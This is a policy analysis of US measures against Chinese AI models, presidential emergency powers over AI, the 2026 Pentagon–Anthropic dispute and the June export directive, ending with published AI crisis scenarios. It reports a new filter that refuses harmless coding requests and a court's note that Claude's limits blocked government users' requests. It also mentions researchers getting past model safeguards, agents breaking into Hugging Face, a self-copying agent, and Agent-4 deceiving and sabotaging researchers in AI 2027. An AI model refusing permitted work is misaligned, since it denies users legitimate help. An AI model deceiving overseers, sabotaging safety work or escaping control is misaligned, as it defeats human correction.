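Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led officials to reconsider measures against Chinese models in the private sector. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), which summarises a report by Axios, describes several that the administration had already discussed. The Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List and had drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over foreign information technology. The administration had also discussed requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if attackers compromised them.

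The earlier efforts stalled when officials worried about innovation objected. Several of these officials had left by July, and national security officials had gained influence. Even so, the administration preferred government purchasing rules, warnings about security flaws, and the threat of the Entity List, an approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. On 29 July Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary for tighter export controls and broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

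By mid-November the administration was discussing an even milder measure, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The plan would discourage the use of Chinese models without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. ChinaTechNews names Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service, as a likely target. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

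Congress has also investigated companies that use Chinese models and tried to promote alternatives. Two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

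| Measure | What it would restrict | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and state bans on DeepSeek | Use on official devices | Introduced from early 2025 |
| Section 1532, fiscal 2026 defence act | Pentagon use of DeepSeek's models | In force |
| Section 1651, Senate defence bill for fiscal 2027 | Pentagon use of models from ten more developers, and of models derived from them | No final bill by mid-November |
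| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced on 1 October |
| Entity List, over distillation | American exports to Chinese developers | Considered but not used |
| Commerce's powers over foreign information technology | Potentially, business use of Chinese models | Draft rules stalled |
| Compulsory disclosure | Nothing directly | Under discussion in November |
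| Rule on overseas data centres | Chinese companies' use of American chips | Issued on 16 November |

### The dispute over distillation

Much of the case for punishing Moonshot and its Chinese rivals rests on distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of stealing American laboratories' work on an "industrial scale". Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a law the same month that would require the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and consider sanctions, through the Entity List or emergency economic powers. FDD Action (2026), a group that campaigns for tougher policies on China, listed distillation, chip smuggling and remote cloud access among the ways Beijing was closing the gap. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in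 July that sanctions were possible if the government found Chinese companies guilty.

Distillation is less obviously theft. American law generally gives no copyright in text generated entirely by a machine, so a developer's clearest complaint is often that a customer broke its terms of service. Breaking those terms is a weak basis for the penalties the government uses against arms dealers, though a customer who opened thousands of accounts under false names would be easier to prosecute.

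Zhou describes measures that Anthropic announced in October to stop distillation of its models. Customers can no longer edit a conversation's history in ways that help them extract Claude's reasoning, and older models can't access the reasoning of newer ones. Anthropic also uses a two-stage system to detect bulk extraction. It cuts the usage limits of customers it suspects, bans their accounts or charges them for requests that return nothing useful.

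Anthropic reported that these measures cut the reasoning text people could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It put the false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million honest customers. Anthropic also admitted losing revenue and asked other American companies to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise switch to another model.

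The figures measure what is extracted from Claude, not how much Chinese developers depend on it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still close behind the best closed models in November, but Moonshot probably did most of the model's training before the new defences existed. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that would be some evidence that distillation had helped them, and that an American slowdown would also slow China.

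David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, has suggested that companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to act against open models. Companies can also respond faster than Congress. But their defences cannot remove abilities that Chinese models have already acquired, and each company decides how much revenue to give up for them.

### Banning an app, a hosted service or a set of weights

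An employer can block DeepSeek's app on the phones and laptops it manages. The government would need something like the TikTok law to stop everyone else from using the app, and the chatbot's website would still be accessible.

A hosted service is harder to block because a business can reach the same model in several ways. To use Kimi, it can send requests to Moonshot's computers in China or pay an American company to run the model in Virginia. The government could prohibit both, and American hosts would probably obey because they have offices, bank accounts and other customers to lose. A business determined to use Kimi could then turn to a host in another country.

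The Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology suit services of this kind. Since 2019 the department has been able to prohibit transactions involving technology from a foreign adversary if they threaten national security. In 2024 it used this power to ban new sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and to stop updates for existing American customers. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban worked even on copies already installed. A downloaded AI model doesn't depend on updates in the same way. It will write code or find software flaws just as well next year, although newer models will overtake it.

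Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at certain chokepoints, such as access to chips.

The Entity List would do even less to stop downloads. It restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they receive from it, though some accounts describe it as a way to block American access to Chinese models. A listing might make American customers' lawyers wary and make it harder for the developer to buy chips, but it would not remove existing copies of the model. The Biden administration added Zhipu, now better known as Z.ai, to the list in January 2025, and the company still went on to publish GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities.

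Senator Hawley's failed 2025 bill would have gone furthest by banning all imports of Chinese AI technology, which could include downloads. Inside Global Tech's *Senator Hawley Introduces Sweeping U.S.-China AI Decoupling Bill* (2025) notes that the bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it. Such a law would deter banks and hospitals, which have compliance departments, but would have little effect on a criminal gang that was already breaking more serious laws.

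### Four ways the rules reach American companies

Suppose a software company in Ohio retrains Qwen to summarise patients' medical records. It sells the product to private hospitals, military hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It has no office in China and sends no data there.

Under the China FIREWALL Act, this company would lose its sales to Veterans Affairs. It could still sell the same product to private hospitals. American software vendors would have to know which models their products rely on, including any that came from a supplier. The act would limit American use of Chinese models without slowing frontier development, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't build their main products on Qwen.

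Section 1651 would end the sales to military hospitals, even if the company had renamed the model and changed most of its behaviour. It defines a derivative model as one whose weights, parameters or training outputs are "derived in whole or in material part from another artificial intelligence model". This includes models made by retraining, compression, merging or distillation. Without this definition, a supplier could evade the ban by lightly modifying Kimi and giving it an American name.

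But the definition could cover companies that Washington wants to help. Nvidia trained some of its 2025 Nemotron models partly on outputs from DeepSeek's R1, and Nemotron is one of the American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models. The Pentagon would have to decide how much training data from a Chinese model counts as a "material part". Section 1651 also treats any company that provides a derivative of a Chinese company's model as a "covered artificial intelligence company", the same label it gives Chinese developers. On a literal reading, that label would apply to Anysphere, which built Cursor's Composer 2 on a version of Kimi and belongs to SpaceX, one of the Pentagon's most important contractors.

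Restrictions on Chinese AI models would mainly burden start-ups and open-weight developers that save money by building on those models, and could slow some of them down. They would have little effect on the companies with the most powerful closed models.

The third route is through the companies that supply computing power. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect ownership or control. Companies with sales under way to Malaysia and the four other countries that Commerce singled out have 90 days to obtain the new licences.

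Commerce issued the 132-page rule under a 2018 export-control law, without first asking for public comment. It came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down following reports about his relationship with a Chinese business associate. She reportedly helped broker $12 billion in chip deals, and some of those chips may have reached China. Officials must have started writing such a long rule well before then, so the scandal can at most have sped it up. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

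The rule limits trade with China, not the size or abilities of American models. An American developer that rents computers in Malaysia might wait longer for new chips, but it could train any model it wanted on them.

In June, Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, a bill to address Chinese companies' renting of chips from American cloud providers (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Providers that suspect a customer currently risk legal trouble if they give its records to the government, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*. The bill is meant to reduce that risk and make reporting easier.

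Controls on publishing weights would restrict American developers most directly. To stop China from using American open-weight models, the government could require a licence before anyone published one. American export rules generally exempt publicly available technology. President Biden's January 2025 rule on AI exports covered the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, and the Trump administration dropped it that May. Reflection AI, an American start-up, was able to publish its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, in October 2026.

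Requiring a licence to publish model weights would be a security control. Companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Reflection would need the licence, while OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling access to closed models. The requirement would limit the release of American frontier models but not their training. It would also undermine Washington's effort to replace Chinese open-weight models with American ones, because China's Moonshot could keep publishing. For that reason it seems the least likely of the four, unless an attacker used an American open-weight model to cause the crisis.

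### Whether the rules protect the leading companies

Sacks argues that the leading closed laboratories, which he calls a duopoly, "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". People familiar with the administration's discussions told Axios that large AI companies or their allies proposed restrictions on open models every few months. These companies have a commercial motive, because Chinese models are cheaper and in October took the top three places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models.

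OpenRouter's users are probably more price-conscious than most businesses, so its rankings may exaggerate how much of the American market a ban would affect. Some of the gains from a ban would go to American open-weight developers instead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection, an American open-weight developer, and can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model.

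The incumbents' warnings could be true despite their motive, since a cheap model can also be dangerous. But the motive gives Congress a reason to ask whether a proposed rule would also apply to an American model with the same abilities. A limit on hacking ability would apply to both countries' models, while a list of banned Chinese companies would not restrict the strongest American ones.

### A step towards domestic oversight or a substitute for it

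Rules against Chinese models may give officials tools they could later use on American ones. To enforce section 1651, for example, the Pentagon would need to know where each model came from. The next section of the Senate bill would therefore require any contractor whose product uses AI to submit a detailed record of its models, training data and hardware, and to be able to supply an updated version within 48 hours. The requirement would also cover products built entirely on American models.

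The same bill would stop the Pentagon from buying certain models until they had passed tests for biological risks, starting about two years after the bill became law. Since the Pentagon would already be avoiding Chinese models, the tests would apply mostly to American ones. A developer that sells the same model to the Pentagon and the public might make that model safer for everyone, but it could instead make a separate military version or give up the contract.

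Defence law already contains some requirements of this sort. Lawfare explains that the fiscal 2026 act ordered security standards for AI that will become conditions of the relevant contracts. LawAI notes that the act also requires a common framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses.

Some members of Congress want both restrictions on Chinese AI and safety rules for American developers. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a sponsor of the No Adversarial AI Act, said of American and Chinese AI alike that "it should not be released until we know it's safe", according to The Washington Times (2025). Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained that the president's June 2026 order on frontier models lacked "real teeth" because it was voluntary. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he called for developers to share dangerous models with the government before release.

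Others have tried to use the defence bill for domestic safety. Latta, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed an antitrust exemption so that AI companies could share information about security risks and coordinate ways to reduce them, including delays. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment, reproduced on govinfo, on similar collaboration. The House proposal wouldn't require restraint, but permitting it could still matter to companies that say they can't slow down alone.

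The opposite view is that restrictions on China let politicians look tough on AI without confronting American developers. The administration's disclosure plan fits this description well, because officials saw it as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models while still opposing AI regulation in general. None of the measures in the table above would have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, since the agents used an American company's models. A federal purchasing ban also would not stop a gang from using a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 to attack the power grid.

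The second view fits events better so far. The Commerce Department has issued a binding rule on Chinese access to chips, while the testing and record-keeping requirements for American models are still in a bill that Congress has not passed. Even if it passed, those requirements would cover only what the Pentagon buys. Identifying Chinese customers also doesn't help a cloud provider judge whether an American customer's model is safe.

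A crisis could still make these tools useful for restraint, much as 9/11 revived the abandoned plan for identity checks at banks. If the Pentagon were already testing American models for biological risks when an AI-assisted attack took place, Congress could extend those tests to every large developer much faster than it could design new ones. But Congress might choose to ban Moonshot instead, which would be quicker and have fewer American opponents.

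## Emergency powers a US president could use

Congress moved quickly on the Patriot Act and the TikTok law, but they still took 45 and 50 days. A president facing an AI crisis could act on the first day with powers Congress has already granted. Congress wrote most of these powers to deal with foreign enemies, military supplies or wartime communications, so a president would have to interpret them somewhat broadly to use them on AI.

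### When a president may act alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power.

Courts now usually follow a test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. If Congress has said nothing, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on the circumstances. Presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

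No statute obviously authorizes a president to stop every American company from training frontier models for six months. Government lawyers would have to argue that the president can act where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and Truman lost the steel seizure case even though the country was at war and needed steel. An order against exporting a particular model would rest on a statute, so the lawyers could argue about what the statute means. Presidents therefore have a strong reason to fit their actions into an existing law.

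| Power | What the president or a department must find | Could it slow American AI? | Could it speed it up? | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | An emergency, which the act does not define | Only through other laws | Only through other laws | After a year, unless the president renews it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | A little, by cutting off foreign business | Not directly | With the emergency |
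| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | A little, through reporting duties | Yes, with money and priority for supplies | Most powers expire unless Congress renews them |
| Export Control Reform Act | A security or foreign policy reason to control an export | Yes, by blocking a release | Not directly | No expiry date |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | War or a threat of war; for radio, also other emergencies | Yes, by cutting connections | No | For wires, within six months of the threat's end |

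### Emergency declarations and sanctions

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president use more than a hundred powers in other laws by declaring an emergency and naming the powers he means to use. Successive presidents often renew an emergency for decades. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him.

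After an AI attack, a president would probably want to invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. The act lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The threat must come at least substantially from abroad, so attribution matters. If investigators blamed Chinese spies for a blackout, the president could freeze the spies' assets and forbid Americans to do business with the company whose model they used. The president could not use the act if an American company's AI agent had wiped hospital records by mistake, because the threat would not be foreign.

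Congress also barred presidents from using IEEPA to restrict the import or export of "informational materials" such as books and films. Judges relied on this exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A company that published or downloaded an open-weight model could try the same defence, since weights are a file of numbers and a chatbot's answers are mostly text. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs are arguably informational materials.

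The Supreme Court limited IEEPA further on 20 February 2026, when it ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress. A president who tried a new use of IEEPA, such as a levy on AI computing, would now face a more sceptical court. But the government had already collected more than $130 billion from the tariffs, and it imposed replacements under another law within hours of the ruling, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

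Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is much cruder. In a national emergency the president can close radio stations and many devices that emit radio waves. The president can close "wire" facilities, which might include the cables between a data centre and its users, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. The government must compensate the owners. No president has used the section to shut down the internet.

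A president might consider using Section 706 of the Communications Act to shut down networks if an AI agent were copying itself from one to another. But it would be hard to proclaim the required threat of war unless a foreign state was behind the agent, and a shutdown would also cut off hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to stop the agent. The section includes nothing like a power to require safety tests.

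### The Defense Production Act

A president can use the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 without declaring an emergency, and the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. It lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. After a blackout, officials could send scarce transformers to damaged substations. They could also accelerate AI development by sending transformers, gas turbines and chips to data centres that work for the military. The act also lets the government lend money to manufacturers or promise to buy their products.

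Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act freely. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to respond to COVID-19, that Biden also used it for clean energy, and that Trump has since used it to increase mineral and energy production.

The Defense Production Act is less useful for slowing AI. Biden's 2023 executive order used the act's information-gathering provisions to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest models, but those duties ended when Trump revoked the order. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

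A little-known provision allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. This could help companies that say they can't slow down alone, since the president could in principle let the leading developers agree to pause together. Opponents would ask how a pause helped national defence.

Congress has to keep renewing most of the Defense Production Act. It let the act lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it in two steps to 30 September 2026, and a House bill proposed another five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists some provisions with no expiry date. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not award new contracts with priority status, but existing ones were unaffected, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects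 on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An administration that expected a lapse could therefore sign its most important contracts beforehand.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the AI developer Anthropic. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the military under restrictions that included bans on using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

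In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the DPA to compel it to comply. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

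The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in an article republished by LawAI that whether the act could have compelled Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon wanted. A demand for a product that Anthropic already sold would look fairly ordinary, but a demand to retrain Claude to accept tasks it now refuses would be closer to designing the product for the company.

The government never tested this. After Anthropic refused, Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. However, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Officials had excluded Anthropic rather than compelling it, and the company estimated that this might reduce its 2026 revenue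 by several billion dollars.

Courts have disagreed about the exclusion, partly because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled on one of them, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition, that the government had punished it for its criticism, and that officials had denied it a fair process. She also accepted evidence that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the military has installed it.

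A week later, the Pentagon said Anthropic was still designated a supply chain risk, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The Pentagon had also used a law that covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under that law. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation under that law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Claude's built-in limits had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its options, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

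Lin rejected Anthropic's argument from *Youngstown* because she thought the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional authority when he told agencies to stop using Claude. Her reasoning would not much help a president who wanted to stop a company from selling to private customers, because choosing what the government uses is a far more ordinary part of his job.

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on what an AI model could do, and its argument would have been more persuasive during a war. A crisis that made AI look like a vital weapon could therefore lead a president to override developers' voluntary safety limits.

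### The June 2026 order and directive

Export-control law turned out to be the quickest way to stop the release of an American model. The Commerce Department can use the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 without a declared emergency, by writing privately to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often sent such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a letter about exports can affect what a company does in its American offices.

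On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI and security after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, as Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in this voluntary scheme authorised compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

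On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several people who said officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the new order's first test case.

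*White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called Treasury Secretary Bessent about it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to any foreigner anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

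On 26 June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal."

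**30 June.** Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to general sale the next day.

#### The legal basis

The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. In it, he cited a provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review points out that the rule was an odd choice because the letter covered foreigners from every country, including allies. Lutnick did not say which military intelligence uses worried him.

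It is also unclear whether using a chatbot involves an export. A Fable user in Paris receives answers but never the model's weights. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a "release" of it. The department could reply that access to a model is enough to distill it, but this argument would probably fail, according to Harvard Law Review. Under the rules, giving foreigners in the United States finished software does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the code.

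The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive restricted informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave judges less reason to decide the question.

#### Two accounts of the same week

A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. David Sacks said the White House had asked Amodei to fix Fable or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. An official familiar with the calls said Anthropic had told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

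People close to Anthropic denied any retreat or refusal. They said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that officials gave no details in the first call but asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

The danger is disputed too. According to Fox Business, officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had separately reported progress towards a general way around the safeguards. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that Amazon's method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. If that is right, the directive kept foreigners from getting help they could easily find elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the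 government published no evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

#### The conditions

According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick said when he lifted the controls that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

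Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, provide staff to help test them, and set aside computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports. Four weeks earlier, Trump had disclaimed any mandatory approval of new models. His disclaimer applied to the voluntary scheme and Lutnick used a different law, so the two did not formally conflict. But any developer planning a release that summer had to allow for officials stopping it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*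 (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

### How well the checks work

Courts can act quickly when a company has a strong claim. In the Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures within about a month, although her final ruling took six months. Export controls are harder to challenge because Congress exempted them from the law that normally lets people sue agencies for unreasonable decisions. A company generally has to argue instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

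A developer may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, but it complied with the June directive at once and negotiated. It got its models back in eighteen days, probably sooner than a court would have issued a final ruling. In return, it made promises about future models, and no court has reviewed those promises.

If Congress does nothing, most of the DPA expires, but a national emergency continues for as long as the president keeps renewing it. Congress often cannot agree, so these defaults matter a great deal. Export-control law has no expiry date or annual renewal, so the government faced no deadline for reconsidering the June directive.

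Congress can also investigate, withhold money or change the law. These checks are more useful against a policy that lasts years than against an eighteen-day order.

### Proposals for an AI emergency power

Anthropic's proposal and the September Senate draft would both give the government statutory power to block unsafe models. An earlier model bill, published in 2024 by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, went further. It would have created an AI regulator with emergency powers to stop dangerous work, but Congress did not take it up.

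In support of such legislation, Just Security argues that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may be limited to sending private letters to one company at a time. A dedicated law could regulate models based on how dangerous they are rather than whether their users are foreign. It could also cover models that a company uses only internally, like those that broke into Hugging Face. The June directive would not have stopped OpenAI's American staff from running that test.

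Presidents could abuse such a power. Lin found that this administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and a general power to block models would give officials another way to punish critics. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring written evidence, equal treatment of all developers and quick court review.

Congress could also set a strict time limit on emergency powers over AI. Some members have long wanted every national emergency to end after 30 days unless Congress votes to continue it. A similar limit for AI would protect developers from an indefinite ban, but it would also end a justified pause after a month if Congress could not agree to extend it.

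### Temporary control or lasting restraint

Events in 2026 suggest that executive power is better suited to temporary security controls than to lasting restraint. The June directive was compulsory, but it was brief and didn't restrict training. The broader policy of 2 June was voluntary, and Trump's September order renaming AI "super intelligence" added no powers of this kind.

IEEPA and export controls require a foreign connection, so officials who use them have to describe a safety problem as a problem of foreign access. The government can then resolve that problem by restoring Americans' access to the model, as it did with Mythos on 26 June, even if the model is no safer than before.

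Presidents can also easily undo their predecessors' actions. Biden's reporting rules for AI developers lasted about fifteen months, and his administration's export rule on model weights lasted about four.

But some executive measures last. Biden's 2022 chip controls on China have survived under a president who reversed much of Biden's other AI policy. Chinese chip buyers have few American defenders, whereas hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and Anthropic had the support of lawyers, customers and former officials. An AI crisis handled mainly by the president could therefore leave lasting limits on China but only brief ones on American companies.

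Security control might also last longer than the June episode suggests. Anthropic's promises cover future models and have no published end date, and OpenAI accepted a limited release without a public order. If officials made such requests before every major release, they would have a licensing system in practice, although its standards would be secret and a new president could abandon it without a vote.

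A president who wanted restraint could try to impose it by having Commerce send every leading American developer the same letter and refuse export licences until a model had passed an outside test. Most companies would have to delay their releases or find a reliable way to serve only Americans. They could still train new models and use them internally, and Moonshot could still publish its weights. The companies would have much more reason to sue over a permanent system than Anthropic had over an eighteen-day interruption, and courts might reject the government's claim that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

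## Crises and races in published AI scenarios

No president has yet had to use these powers in a real AI crisis, but forecasters have imagined such crises in detail, and officials have played through some in exercises. These scenarios can show steps that a general argument leaves out, such as who would be present when the government decided, though they are much weaker evidence of what it would decide.

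### What a scenario forecast claims

A probability forecast gives the chance of an outcome as a number, such as a 30 percent chance that Congress will pass a frontier AI law by the end of 2028. If a forecaster makes many such forecasts, others can check whether the events the forecaster called 30 percent likely happened about 30 percent of the time.

A scenario forecast is a single story in which each event leads to the next. Detailed stories almost never come true in full. If a story has ten turning points, and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent.

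Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known AI scenario, accepts this trade-off. He says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a story in detail produces specific hypotheses, which can be valuable even when they are unlikely. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios instead of one to show how different assumptions lead to different problems.

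### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's AI does more and more of the company's research, so each model speeds up the development of the next. Kokotajlo, the lead author, later testified at the Senate's hearing on rogue AI.

In the scenario "AI 2027", the US president decides against nationalising OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, on the advice of technology executives. Soon afterwards, in February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of the company's Agent-2 model, which is almost as good at hacking as the best humans. The White House responds by adding military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The attacks do little damage because China has cut its main data centre off from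 outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

By May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners and some employees who sympathise with AI safety. In August the government tightens chip exports and turns down Chinese approaches on arms control. The theft leads to security controls and restrictions aimed at foreigners, but nobody slows OpenBrain down.

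In September, safety researchers at OpenBrain find signs that Agent-4, which by then does most of the company's research, is deceiving them and sabotaging their work. Someone leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. European leaders demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join them.

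This is an AI crisis in the sense used here, even though nobody has died, and most of the blame falls on an American company. In the game described earlier, the memo raises the danger from racing (h), while a rival close behind keeps the loss from being left behind (d) high.

In AI 2027, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. Worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4, OpenBrain's latest AI. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The scenario then splits into two endings, depending on whether the committee decides to slow down or keep racing.

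| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
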